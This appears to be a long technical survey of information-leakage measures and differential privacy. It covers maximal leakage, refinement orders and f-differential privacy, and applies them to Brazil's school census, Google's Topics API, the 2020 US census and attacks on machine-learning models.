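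Issa and colleagues required that a designer be able to explain what a bound on leakage guarantees, and that the guarantee assume as little as possible about the adversary. In their model, X is the secret that feeds the channel, here the keystroke timings, and the adversary wants to guess U, something related to X such as a password, a home address or a political affiliation. The designer does not know which U the adversary wants to guess or how it depends on X. *Maximal leakage* is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the chance of guessing U, over every possible U. If it is ℓ bits, the chance of guessing any such U grows by a factor of at most 2^ℓ.

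This definition searches over infinitely many variables U, and even a yes-or-no X may require a U with very many values. But Issa and colleagues prove that the resulting leakage equals the logarithm of the sum of the column maxima, provided that no secret has prior probability zero. It cannot be larger, because min-capacity limits the leakage about any correlated secret. Zarrabian and Sadeghi conclude that an adversary who wants to learn such a U poses no threat beyond those that gain functions already describe.

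To show that some U reaches the limit, Issa and colleagues "shatter" each secret into pieces of equal probability. In the cancer example, suppose a clinic uses 125 codes, one for patients with cancer and 124 that it assigns at random to patients without it. Each code has a probability of 1/125. An adversary who sees the test result guesses the code correctly with probability 1.83/125, up from 1/125 without the result. This is the same factor increase as for the bets at fair odds.

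Issa and colleagues complain that nobody had given an operational meaning to the gain function that reaches the maximum in g-leakage theory. The bet with a fair bookmaker seems to provide one, though guessing a hidden password is a more natural example for a security engineer. Issa and colleagues prove that their own measure keeps the same value if the adversary gets several guesses, chooses the target only after seeing the output, or has any nonnegative gain function. Accepting near guesses can't raise it either.

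Maximal leakage also limits how far an adversary's chance of success can rise in absolute terms. Let F = 2^ℓ. The chance beforehand is at least 1/F times the chance afterwards. Since the chance afterwards is at most 1, the increase is at most 1 − 1/F. For a yes-or-no record at ε = 0.1, this limit is 4.8 percentage points. In the password example, the adversary who wants any one account reaches the limit, with a rise of 1 − 1/1,024.

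Mutual information never exceeds maximal leakage, but it can be much smaller. For one yes-or-no answer given by randomised response at ε = 0.1, the mutual information is at most 0.0018 bits and the maximal leakage is 0.070 bits. The ratio of maximal leakage to mutual information grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so no fixed multiple of mutual information can bound an adversary's guesses.

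Issa and colleagues also supply a simple composition rule, which Alvim and colleagues had found missing in 2015. If two outputs depend on the same secret and their randomness is independent, their joint maximal leakage is at most the sum of their individual leakages. Asking the coin-flip survey question twice can therefore leak at most 1.17 bits, although the actual leakage is still 0.585 bits. *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) bounds the leakage of secrets that pass through a network of noisy steps, using the properties of each step.

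Designers can use maximal leakage to compare defences. For the SSH example, Issa and colleagues assume that packets arrive at random and compare two ways of disguising their timing that each delay a packet by about one keystroke on average. Over the time it takes to type eight characters, a queue with random delays can increase an adversary's chance of guessing something about the timings by a factor of up to 8.9 million. Sending the packets in four batches at regular intervals, with at most 19 packets in each, limits the factor to about 160,000, because each batch has only 20 possible sizes. The probability that a batch overflows and loses packets is about one in a trillion.

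### Gains that depend on confidence

Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, generalise maximal leakage by changing how the adversary is rewarded. The adversary assigns a probability to each possible value of U and gains g(t), where t is the probability assigned to the true value. With g(t) = t, the gain is the chance that a random guess drawn from those probabilities is right, and the measure is ordinary maximal leakage. Other choices of g can reward caution. Under g(t) = √t, for instance, an adversary who spreads probability over every value always gains something, while one who puts it all on a single value gains nothing if that value is wrong.

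*Maximal g-leakage* is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output can raise the expected gain, over all U. Kurri and colleagues prove that it never exceeds maximal leakage if g has no negative values. They call their approach fundamentally different from that of Alvim and colleagues, whose gain functions depend on the true value and the guess. But if we treat each complete assignment of probabilities as a single action, as in the forecaster example, the proof of the Miracle theorem covers this case too.

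Many choices of g reach the limit. Maximal g-leakage equals maximal leakage whenever g is concave, starts at g(0) = 0 and has a finite, positive slope there, as g(t) = 1 − (1 − t)² does. If U has very many possible values, each with a small probability, the adversary can spread its guess over so many of them that each gets a probability near zero. There g is almost a straight line, so the adversary does proportionally as well as one with g(t) = t.

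The square root has an infinite slope at zero, so this argument does not apply to it, and the leakage can be smaller. In the coin-flip survey, an observer who considers both answers equally likely starts with an expected gain of √0.5 ≈ 0.707. After a "yes" report, the best choice assigns 90% to a true "yes" and 10% to a true "no", which raises the expected gain by 11.8% to 0.791. No other U allows a larger increase, whereas the chance of a correct guess can rise by 50%. A designer who was sure that every adversary had such a reward could therefore justify adding less noise, but that justification would fail if an adversary simply wanted to guess right.

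The square root belongs to a family of gain functions behind *maximal α-leakage*, a measure by Liao and colleagues. At α = 1, maximal α-leakage equals Shannon's channel capacity, the largest mutual information over all priors, and it approaches maximal leakage as α grows. Zarrabian and Sadeghi fit this family into the theory of g-leakage by replacing the adversary's expected gain with other kinds of average, which differ from it much as a root mean square differs from a plain mean. *A Generalized Leakage Interpretation of Alpha-Mutual Information* (2026) uses the same kind of average to interpret a wider group of information measures in terms of an adversary's decisions and gains.

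## Does a smaller ε always mean less leakage?

A mechanism with a smaller ε can leak more than one with a larger ε. Suppose a mechanism holds one person's yes-or-no answer. In 99% of runs it outputs "no comment", and in the other 1% it outputs a yes or no that matches the person's answer with probability 0.9.

| True answer | "no comment" | "yes" | "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
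| no | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

In each of the last two columns, the entries differ by a factor of 9, so ε = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The column maxima sum to 1.008, which gives a min-capacity of 0.0115 bits. The coin-flip survey has half this ε, ln 3 ≈ 1.10, but its min-capacity is 0.585 bits, about 50 times as large. The rare-answer mechanism raises an adversary's chance of guessing right from 50% to 50.4%, while the survey raises it from 50% to 75%.

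The two measures disagree because ε depends only on the most revealing output, however rarely it occurs, while min-entropy leakage averages over all outputs. For 1,000 people, the rare-answer mechanism publishes about ten answers that are each 90% reliable, while the survey publishes 1,000 answers that are each 75% reliable.

### Leakage at a single output

Max-case leakage measures what an adversary can gain from the most revealing output. For a given prior and gain function, it is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any single output raises the adversary's best expected gain. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, look at one output y at a time and take the worst case over all gain functions without negative values. They prove that the result, the *pointwise maximal leakage* of y, is

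ln of the largest p(x|y)/π(x) = ln of the largest p(y|x)/p(y),

where both maxima are over the secrets x that have a nonzero prior probability. No expected gain can grow by more than this factor, because no secret's probability does. The bookmaker who offers fair odds shows that the limit is attainable. A $1 bet on x pays 1/π(x) dollars, so the best bet after output y returns p(x|y)/π(x) dollars on average, for whichever x makes this largest.

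The average of these returns over the outputs is the sum of the column maxima, because each output y contributes p(y) times the largest p(y|x)/p(y), which equals the largest p(y|x). At a 50% prior, the survey's return is $1.50 after either report. The rare-answer mechanism's return is $1.00 after "no comment" and $1.80 after an answer, for an average of $1.008.

Pointwise maximal leakage depends on the prior. Its connection to ε is simplest under local differential privacy, where any two inputs are adjacent. Let M be the largest entry in column y, and x* the secret in that row. Every other entry in the column is at least M·e^(−ε), so

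p(y) ≥ M · (π(x*) + e^(−ε)·(1 − π(x*))).

The factor M/p(y) is therefore at most 1/(π(x*) + e^(−ε)·(1 − π(x*))), which never exceeds e^ε. It can also get as close to e^ε as we like. If ε is the smallest value for which the mechanism satisfies the definition, some column has two entries whose ratio is exactly e^ε. We can choose a prior that puts almost all the probability on the row with the smaller entry and the rest on the row with the larger one. Then p(y) is almost equal to the smaller entry, and the factor is almost e^ε. The largest max-case leakage over all priors is therefore exactly ε, as a limit. In the survey, the factor approaches 3 as a true "yes" becomes less likely beforehand:

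| Prior probability of a true "yes" | Factor after a "yes" report |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 |
| 10% | 2.50 |
| 1% | 2.94 |
| 0.1% | 2.99 |

ε is thus the right measure for someone worried about a secret that the adversary considers very unlikely. If the prior is known to be less extreme, ε overstates the leakage. For truncated geometric noise with a local guarantee of ε, Saeidian and colleagues show that the pointwise maximal leakage under a uniform prior is at most ε/2.

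Saeidian and colleagues also consider requiring low leakage only with high probability, but post-processing can break such a guarantee. Their example has four equally likely secrets. With probability 5/6, the output is one of two common ones, each with a factor of 1.2. Otherwise, it is one of two rare outputs that reveal the secret completely. Merging each rare output with a common one produces two outputs with a factor of 4/3, so every output now exceeds the limit of 1.2. They repair the guarantee by bounding the leakage from every *set* of outputs whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold.

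### Refinement

A data holder replacing one mechanism with another may not know what adversaries want. Comparing the mechanisms by *refinement* avoids having to guess. Channel A refines channel B if A = B·R for some channel R, which means someone could produce A's output from B's output without access to the secret. Anyone who sees B's output could run R and act on the result as they would on A's output, so no adversary can gain more from A than from B.

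The converse is also true, though harder to prove. The full result, which Alvim, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) call the *Coriaceous theorem* in *A novel analysis of utility in privacy pipelines*, is that A never leaks more than B, for any prior and any gain function, exactly when A is B followed by post-processing. If no post-processing step R turns B into A, some adversary does better against A than against B.

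One can find such an adversary using geometry. The channels that post-processing can make from B form a convex set. If A lies outside this set, a flat surface separates the two, and the surface's coefficients can serve as a gain function. *Refinement Orders for Quantitative Information Flow and Differential Privacy* (Chatzikokolakis, Fernandes and Palamidessi, 2020) gives an efficient procedure that finds the set's closest channel to A, called A*, and uses the entries of A − A* as the adversary's gains.

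Neither the survey nor the rare-answer mechanism refines the other. The survey leaks more to someone who simply guesses, but the rare-answer mechanism leaks more to someone who acts only when at least 80% sure, such as an adversary who earns $1 for a correct accusation and loses $4 for a wrong one. If this adversary starts out 50% sure, a survey report makes them only 75% sure, so they never act on it. The rare-answer mechanism makes them 90% sure in 1% of runs, so they act in those runs and earn an average of half a cent per run over all runs.

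Refinement never increases ε, because post-processing cannot weaken differential privacy. For randomised response, a smaller ε also implies refinement. For example, flipping 45% of the survey's reports at random lowers the chance of a true report from 75% to 52.5%, which is randomised response at ε = 0.1.

When there are only two inputs, randomised response is the most revealing mechanism for a given ε, and every other ε-differentially private mechanism refines it. The rare-answer mechanism is randomised response at ε = ln 9 with 99% of the reports deleted. ε therefore limits what an adversary can gain, but a mechanism may leak far less than that limit allows. According to Gonze and colleagues, no single mechanism is the most revealing when there are three or more inputs.

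### Refinement for the worst case

Average-case gains can hide a rare but disastrous output, so Chatzikokolakis and colleagues add two orders based on the worst case. They test all three orders directly on the channel tables, in polynomial time:

- *Average-case refinement* is the ordinary kind. Testing it means solving the linear equations A = B·R for a channel R.
- *Max-case refinement* requires that A's most revealing output never be worse than B's, for any prior and a very broad class of vulnerability measures. This is true exactly when, starting from a uniform prior, every posterior that A can produce is a mixture of posteriors that B can produce.
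- *Privacy-based refinement* compares the secrets two at a time. For each pair, the largest ratio between their entries in any column must be no greater in A than in B.

Average-case refinement implies max-case refinement, which implies privacy-based refinement, which implies that A's ε is no larger. None of these implications works in reverse.

Max-case refinement does not imply average-case refinement, as the survey and the rare-answer mechanism show. From a 50% prior, the survey produces posteriors of 25% and 75%, which both lie between the rare-answer mechanism's 10% and 90%. The survey is therefore a max-case refinement of the rare-answer mechanism, even though it leaks far more on average.

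An example from Chatzikokolakis and colleagues shows how comparing mechanisms by ε alone can mislead. Three mechanisms report whether a person is rich. The table gives the probability that each reports "not rich".

| True situation | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| poor | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| average | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| rich | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

M₁ has ε = ln 3, while M₂ and M₃ both have ε = ln 2. M₃ is a safe replacement for M₁, because it is M₁ with one report in six flipped. M₂ is not a safe replacement, because some adversaries learn more from it than from M₁. For example, an adversary who knows that the person isn't poor and considers "average" and "rich" equally likely guesses right 62.5% of the time with M₁ and 66.7% of the time with M₂.

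M₂ also fails the max-case test. For the same adversary, a "rich" report raises the probability that the person is rich to 60% under M₁ and 67% under M₂. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues say that none of their three orders holds between M₁ and M₂. But M₂ meets their definition of privacy-based refinement, because no pair of situations has a larger ratio in M₂ than in M₁.

Privacy-based refinement is useful when a system first computes a statistic and then adds noise. If one noise step refines another in this sense, it can replace the other for any query, and nobody has to work out how sensitive the query is. Suppose a database holds the ages, from 0 to 100, of at least 100 people. Changing one record moves the average age by at most about one year, but can move the minimum by 100 years. Randomised response at ε on either statistic is ε-differentially private. Truncated geometric noise with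 the same parameter is ε-differentially private for the rounded average but only 100ε-differentially private for the minimum. Randomised response can therefore safely replace geometric noise for both statistics, but replacing randomised response with geometric noise is unsafe for the minimum.

### Which mechanisms can be compared by ε?

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues apply the three orders to common families of mechanisms on whole numbers. Here ε limits the factor by which an output's probability can change for each step between two inputs.

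| Replacement | Average-case refinement | Max-case refinement | Privacy-based refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response, with a lower ε | yes | yes | yes |
| Geometric noise, infinite or truncated, with a lower ε | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential mechanism, with a lower ε | conjectured | conjectured | conjectured |
| Geometric noise cut off to fewer outputs than inputs, with a lower ε | no | no | yes |
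| Truncated geometric noise by randomised response, with the same ε | not in general | not in general | yes |
| Exponential mechanism by randomised response, with the same ε | no | no | no |

Lowering ε within a family is therefore usually safe, but comparing ε across families is not. The last row comes from four locations along a street, with the office at the first. The exponential mechanism allows a ratio of 4.8 between the first and third locations and 2 between the second and third, while randomised response allows 2.4 for both pairs. A boss who wants to know whether the user is at the office or some way off would prefer the exponential mechanism, but a suspicious partner who wants to know whether the user is at the bakery or the brothel next door would prefer randomised response.

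One mechanism can need a much smaller ε than another to refine it. In experiments with five inputs and five outputs, randomised response at ε = 4 refined truncated geometric noise at ε = 4. The geometric noise refined randomised response at ε = 4 only when its own ε was reduced to about 1.

### Seven protocols with the same ε

Companies can count how many users have each of k values, such as a favourite emoji, without collecting anyone's true value, by having each user's device randomise the value before sending it. Gonze and colleagues work out the channels of seven protocols that do this and compare them by both capacities, namely the sum of the column maxima and e^ε.

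The next table applies their channel descriptions to 50 equally likely values at ε = 2. An adversary who sees no report has a 2% chance of guessing the value.

| Protocol | What the device sends | Sum of column maxima | Chance of guessing the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised randomised response | the true value or a random other one | 6.55 | 13.1% |
| Optimised unary encoding | 50 bits marking the value, with zeros flipped less often than ones | 4.19 | 8.4% |
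| Subset selection | a set of six values that often includes the true one | 4.18 | 8.4% |
| Optimised local hashing | one of eight groups, after randomised response | 4.10 | 8.2% |
| Symmetric unary encoding | 50 bits marking the value, with zeros and ones flipped equally often | 2.72 | 5.4% |
| Thresholded histogram encoding (threshold 0.75) | 50 bits, each from adding Laplace noise and applying a threshold | 2.59 | 5.2% |
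| Binary local hashing | one of two groups, after randomised response | 1.76 | 3.5% |

All seven satisfy the same guarantee, yet an adversary's chance of guessing the value varies almost fourfold. For six of them, the limit for a single output is e² ≈ 7.39. Thresholded encoding has an actual ε of about 1.62, lower than the guaranteed 2, because thresholding discards some of the information in the noisy numbers.

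The ranking also changes with ε. Optimised unary encoding leaks more than the symmetric version up to about ε = 7 and less above that. As ε grows, the sum of column maxima approaches 50 for generalised randomised response but about 25 for optimised unary encoding, which reports the true value's bit as 1 only half the time.

The bit-based protocols are easier to compare by refinement, because they randomise each bit independently. If processing one protocol's randomised bit can produce the other's, applying the same processing to every bit turns the first protocol's whole report into the second's. Gonze and colleagues use this to prove that thresholded encoding refines symmetric unary encoding at any given ε and threshold. Neither an adversary nor an analyst can therefore gain more from thresholded encoding than from symmetric unary encoding. Thresholded encoding also refines the optimised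 version if its threshold is high enough. A threshold of 0.8 is high enough only for ε up to 0.8.

For a single bit, neither unary encoding refines the other. One whole protocol might still refine the other, since a report might be convertible in a way that treats the bits together. Lowering ε always produces a refinement within generalised randomised response and within each of the three bit-based protocols. Gonze and colleagues found no such relation for subset selection or local hashing.

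They also correct an earlier formula for the success rate of attacks on local hashing. With two possible values, two groups and ε = 3, the old formula gives a success rate of 95%. The correct rate is 73%, because half the time both values fall into the same group and the report reveals nothing. In simulations with 1,000 users, both formulas matched the measured success rates when the number of values was large, but only the new one matched when it was small.

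Gonze and colleagues tested the refinement results on click data from a Hungarian news site. Thresholded encoding leaked less than optimised unary encoding whenever its threshold was high enough to meet the theorem's condition. It leaked more in some runs at ε = 8 and ε = 16 where the threshold was too low.

### From one number to a curve

Asking the survey question twice gives ε = ln 9, the same as the rare-answer mechanism, but the two behave very differently. *f-differential privacy*, defined by Dong, Roth and Su, can distinguish them because it replaces the single number with a curve.

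The adversary has to decide which of two adjacent inputs produced the output, and can make two kinds of mistake. In the survey, a false alarm is taking a true "no" for a "yes", and a miss is taking a true "yes" for a "no". For each false-alarm rate α, the *trade-off function* f(α) is the lowest miss rate that any test can achieve. If the output reveals nothing, f(α) = 1 − α. Lower curves mean less privacy. For these mechanisms, the curve consists of straight lines between a few corners:

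| Mechanism | Corners (false-alarm rate, miss rate) |
|---|---|
| Survey, asked once | (0, 1), (0.25, 0.25), (1, 0) |
| Survey, asked twice | (0, 1), (0.0625, 0.4375), (0.4375, 0.0625), (1, 0) |
| Rare-answer mechanism | (0, 1), (0.001, 0.991), (0.991, 0.001), (1, 0) |

ε is the logarithm of the steepest slope, which is 3 for the single survey and 9 for the other two mechanisms. The rest of the curve shows how much that slope matters. The rare-answer mechanism helps an adversary more than the single survey does only if the adversary needs a false-alarm rate or a miss rate below 0.4%.

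Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2025), in *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy*, prove that when there are two inputs, one channel refines another exactly when its curve is nowhere lower. Their proof uses McIver and Morgan's bets, but lets the possible loss be any amount h instead of e^ε. Refinement depends on the expected profits at every h, and with two inputs these bets are enough to detect any difference that matters to an adversary.

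Every curve also has a least private channel that satisfies it. For many curves, including all three in the table, this channel runs randomised response with a randomly chosen ε that the adversary can see. The rare-answer mechanism uses ε = ln 9 in 1% of runs and ε = 0 in the rest. The survey asked twice uses ε = ln 9 when the two reports agree, which happens in 62.5% of runs, and ε = 0 when they disagree.

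The same method gives more accurate composition rules. Adding the two values of ε for the repeated survey would allow a test with both error rates at 10%. Combining the channels first shows that no test can get both error rates below 25%, which is also the limit after one question.

Fernandes and colleagues prove several rules of this kind. Hiding which of two mechanisms produced an output is at least as private as revealing it. The exact gain depends on which outputs the mechanisms share, so it can't be calculated from the two curves alone. Replacing one of two mechanisms with a refinement never makes their joint output less private.

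They also analyse *sub-sampling*, in which a mechanism runs on only a random sample of the records. If each record enters the sample with probability 10%, and the mechanism is randomised response at ε = ln 3, the probability of "yes" is 0.30 with a given record and 0.25 without it. Sub-sampling lowers the ratio of these probabilities from 3 to 1.2, and ε from 1.10 to 0.18.

The curves work well for differential privacy because its definition compares two databases at a time. Fernandes and colleagues, citing the statistician David Blackwell, say that the method does not seem to extend to problems with many secrets. Those problems still require comparing the whole channels.

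### Leakage in a single run

A monitor that watches a running program may need to decide whether it has already leaked too much. The obvious measure compares the adversary's uncertainty before the run with their uncertainty after seeing the actual output, but the result can be negative. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, give the example of a secret that is 00 with probability 7/8 and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. When a program's output reveals that the secret is not 00, the adversary learns the first bit, but the Shannon entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1, so the measured leakage is −0.33 bits. The chance of guessing the secret also appears to fall, from 7/8 to 1/2.

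Soares and colleagues trace the problem to using the same probabilities both to choose the adversary's action and to judge how well it does. They separate these two steps. Before the run, the adversary would have guessed 00. Given what the output revealed, that guess has no chance of being right, whereas the new guess has a 50% chance, so the leakage is positive.

Pointwise maximal leakage avoids negative values in another way, by taking the maximum over every goal an adversary could have. The probability of 10 rises from 1/16 to 1/2, a factor of 8, so the leakage is 3 bits. Pointwise maximal leakage is a better warning if nobody knows what the adversary wants, while the measure of Soares and colleagues can describe a particular adversary.

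A refinement that is safer on average can also leak more in a single run. Suppose a program reports a yes-or-no answer correctly with probability 2/3, and a second step changes each "yes" report to "no" half the time. The final output refines the first report, so it is safer on average. But if the true answer is "no", the first report is "yes" and the second step changes it, someone who sees the first report guesses wrong and someone who sees the final output guesses right. Under the new measure, post-processing cannot increase leakage in a single step of analysis, but it sometimes can over several steps. The measure's average over all outputs agrees with ordinary g-leakage.

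Stopping a run because it has leaked too much can itself reveal something about the secret. Saeidian and colleagues accept this objection but still see reason to measure individual outputs, since any policy for controlling them needs such a measure.

### When more noise helps the analyst

While reproducing a typical application of differential privacy to real data, Alvim and colleagues found that a lower ε gave both better privacy and more useful results. People who tune ε usually assume that lowering it reduces accuracy. The systems they studied add noise to the data and then process the noisy data, for example by counting records or finding the most common value.

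In their framework, an analyst is formally the same as an adversary, someone who sees an output and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. If lowering ε produces a refinement, no analyst does better than before. Further processing can break this relation. Even if one noisy dataset refines another, the statistic computed from the first may not refine the statistic computed from the second. Alvim and colleagues call a system *stable* if this cannot happen.

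Geometric noise with too few outputs is one of the exceptions in the table of families. Suppose a household has one, two or three cars. A survey adds geometric noise to the number, then publishes "one" if the result is below 2 and "two or more" otherwise. An analyst knows that the household has two or three cars, considers both equally likely, and wants to know which.

| ε per car | Chance of "one" if there are two cars | Chance of "one" if there are three | Analyst guesses right |
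|---|---|---|---|
| ln 100 ≈ 4.6 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 50.5% |
| ln 10 ≈ 2.3 | 9.1% | 0.9% | 54.1% |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.7 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 58.3% |

With little noise, both households almost always appear as "two or more". More noise pushes the two-car household below the cutoff more often than the three-car one, so the published category reveals more about which household it describes. With still more noise, the analyst's advantage shrinks until, at ε = 0, the analyst again has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

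The guarantee for each household improves as ε falls, because the largest possible ratio of probabilities gets smaller. But the extra noise helps an adversary who wants to tell two cars from three exactly as much as it helps the analyst. When the analyst wants a statistic about many people, a more accurate result doesn't necessarily help anyone guess an individual record, so lowering ε can benefit both the analyst and the people whose records are used.

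## How are leakage bounds used to judge real data releases?

A leakage bound limits how much an adversary can gain. To turn it into a statement about an attack, someone has to specify what the adversary knows, the prior, the gain function and the baseline for judging the result. Studies of three large data releases made different choices:

| Release | What the adversary has | Prior | Goal | Baseline |
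|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's school census | all the records, plus a few facts about each student | every record equally likely | find a student's record, or guess one attribute | a guess without those facts |
| Google's Topics | one report, plus every user's browsing history | every user equally likely | name the user who sent the report | a random guess |
| 2020 US census | the published tables | any | learn about one person | the same tables with that person's record replaced |

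### Brazil's school census

Each year INEP, Brazil's education statistics agency, publishes a record for nearly every school student in the country, with codes in place of names. According to *Brazil Data Commons* (2025), the data are much more detailed than those of the United States, Australia or the Netherlands. After Brazil adopted a new privacy law, INEP asked researchers to measure the risk. *Flexible and scalable privacy assessment for very large datasets* (Alvim, Fernandes and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 48 million records of the 2018 school census. INEP had added no noise, so no finite ε applied, and the researchers calculated the leakage directly from the data.

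They assumed that the adversary knows the student is in the census and has correct values for some of 11 easily obtained attributes, and they tested all 2,047 combinations. An adversary who knows a student's school and full date of birth does very well:

| Goal | Chance before | Chance after | Factor | Share of errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the student's record | 0.000002% | 89.93% | 43 million | 10% |
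| Guess whether the student has a disability | 97.56% | 99.69% | 1.02 | 13% |
| Guess whether the student uses public school transport | 81.75% | 98.82% | 1.21 | 6% |

For disability, the chance of a correct guess grows by only 2%, because guessing "no disability" is already nearly always right. But the adversary makes only about an eighth as many mistakes as before.

Alvim and colleagues also counted the students whose attributes the adversary could infer with certainty. INEP's staff found this measure the easiest to understand, but it can mislead. For disability, the share of such students rises from 0% to 99.31%, although a guess would already have been right for 97.56% of students. The school's code alone reveals the disability status of 5.9 million students. The adversary can be certain from the code only if everyone at the school has the same status, so most of these students probably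 attend schools that report no disabilities.

The measure also misses harmful inferences that fall short of certainty. Alvim and colleagues imagine an employer who infers that one job applicant has a 30% chance of having a disability and another has a 5% chance, and hires the second. "No disability" is still the best guess about both applicants, so their other measure, the chance of guessing right, would not capture this harm. Capturing it would require a gain function that gives more weight to identifying people with disabilities, like the one in the cancer test.

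INEP then considered publishing only aggregate statistics with some form of differential privacy. For a student with an average chance of disability, the odds against it are 40 to 1. If ε was below ln 40 ≈ 3.7, no output could make "disability" the better guess, provided the adversary already knew the other students' records or those records were unrelated to this student's.

### Google's Topics

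Third-party cookies let an advertising company recognise the same browser on many websites. Google proposed Topics as a replacement. Each week, the browser works out the user's top five topics of interest from a list of 349. When an advertiser on a website asks, the browser reports one of the five at random, except that 5% of the time it picks a topic from the whole list.

In *The Privacy-Utility Trade-off in the Topics API*, Alvim, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) assumed an adversary who knows everyone's browsing history and tries to name the user behind a single report. If all 349 topics appear in somebody's top five, the column maxima sum to 0.05 + 349 × 0.95/5 ≈ 66.4. They tested the model on browsing histories from search logs that AOL released in 2006, treating three months as one reporting period. Only 169 topics appeared in anyone's top five, which lowered the sum to 32.16. The adversary's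 chance of naming the right user therefore rises from 1 in 198,023 to about 1 in 6,200, whereas with cookies the same adversary would always succeed.

Most of this protection comes from reporting a single topic. Revealing all five would raise the adversary's chance by a factor of 110,870. Revealing one of them at random lowers the factor to 33.80, and making 5% of reports random lowers it only to 32.16. But the random reports also bring ε down from infinity to ln 1,327 ≈ 7.2, which matters for users with unusual interests. Suppose only one user has some rare topic in their top five, so that reporting it would identify them with certainty if no reports were random. With 5% random reports, an average of 28 other users send the same topic by chance, and the probability that a given report of it came from this user is only 0.67%. The randomness has little effect on advertisers, since a reported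 topic is genuine at least 95% of the time.

The factor of 32.16 holds for any prior and any goal without penalties, but only for one report. By the composition rule for maximal leakage, four independent reports from different weeks allow a factor of up to 32.16⁴, or about a million. This is more than the number of users, so the bound no longer rules out naming every user correctly. An observer can also learn to recognise random reports, because some topics hardly ever occur on popular websites. In *Privacy & Utility Analysis of the Topics API for the Web*, Beugin and McDaniel (2024) could filter out 25% of random reports after one reporting period and between 49% and 94% after 15 to 30 periods.

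### The 2020 US census

For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau used *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, a variant suited to Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Its parameter, ρ, was 2.56 for the redistricting tables about people. The Bureau also expressed this as ε = 17.14 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, where δ is a small amount added to the right-hand side of the usual inequality. Since e^17.14 is about 28 million, this ε alone would not prevent an adversary from becoming almost certain about anyone's record.

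In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) argue that the guarantee doesn't have to be summarised by a single number. One alternative they give is to apply the hypothesis test behind f-differential privacy to two possible records for the same person. For Gaussian noise, the limits on this test follow from ρ. In the worst case, the two records produce bell curves whose centres are √(2ρ) ≈ 2.26 standard deviations apart. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate then detects the second record at most 47% of the time. An adversary who initially considers the two records equally likely can guess right at most 87% of the time. These figures are approximate because the Bureau used a whole-number version of Gaussian noise, but they are far more informative than a factor of 28 million.

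Kifer and colleagues give a Bayesian reading that uses the causal baseline from the example of Ada and Byron. They count as a loss of privacy only what an adversary can infer about someone from the real tables but could not infer if the Bureau had replaced that person's record. They also analyse particular kinds of inference about a person separately.

A dispute over the 2010 census also concerns the baseline. To show that its older methods were inadequate, the Census Bureau simulated an attack that rebuilt individual records from the published tables and matched them to names. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) treats the attack as a breach if its inferences are right substantially more often than statistical guesses. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) objects that the attacker already knows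 each person's name, address, age and sex, so the attack amounts to inferring race and ethnicity. The Bureau deliberately publishes statistics that let people infer race from an address. Comparing the attack with guesses that use less prior knowledge would therefore exaggerate what the attack adds.

The Census Bureau can no longer use this kind of protection. On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department banned "noise infusion" in all data products from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, write that the order moves the Census Bureau closer to its 1980 standards, which the Bureau itself had called insufficient. Many data experts think the ban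 will make it harder or even impossible to publish useful local statistics while keeping people anonymous, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Tables produced without randomness cannot satisfy differential privacy unless their contents don't depend on the data, so any argument that they are safe has to rest on assumptions about adversaries.

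### Attacks on machine-learning models

A trained model is also an output that depends on people's records. In *membership inference*, an attacker guesses whether someone's record was in the training data. In *attribute inference*, the attacker guesses a missing value in a record, and in *reconstruction*, the whole record. The one-record bound limits all three. If v possibilities are equally likely and the attacker knows every other record, the chance of guessing right is at most e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε):

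| ε | Membership (2 possibilities) | Attribute with 10 values | Record with a million possible versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 0.00027% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 85.8% | 0.0055% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 0.30% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee gives almost no protection against membership inference but still makes reconstruction unlikely. Someone worried only about reconstruction could therefore justify a much larger ε, if they were confident about the prior. If an attacker had already narrowed the million versions down to ten, the limit on their chance of reconstruction would be 99.7% instead of 0.30%.

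Researchers have also defined privacy as protection against particular attacks. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (Bun, Carmosino and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these definitions. *Reconstruction robustness*, by Balle and colleagues, covers only reconstruction attacks, while *narcissus resiliency*, by Cohen and colleagues, also covers membership inference and attacks that single out one person.

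### Bayes security

An attack's success rate can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, as with disability in Brazil's school census. Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes Security*, therefore compare errors:

β = (chance of a wrong guess after seeing the output) / (chance of a wrong guess before).

A β of 1 means that the output does not help the adversary, and a β of 0 means that the adversary always guesses right. The last column of the Brazilian table gives β for each goal. *Bayes security*, written β*, is the lowest β over all priors.

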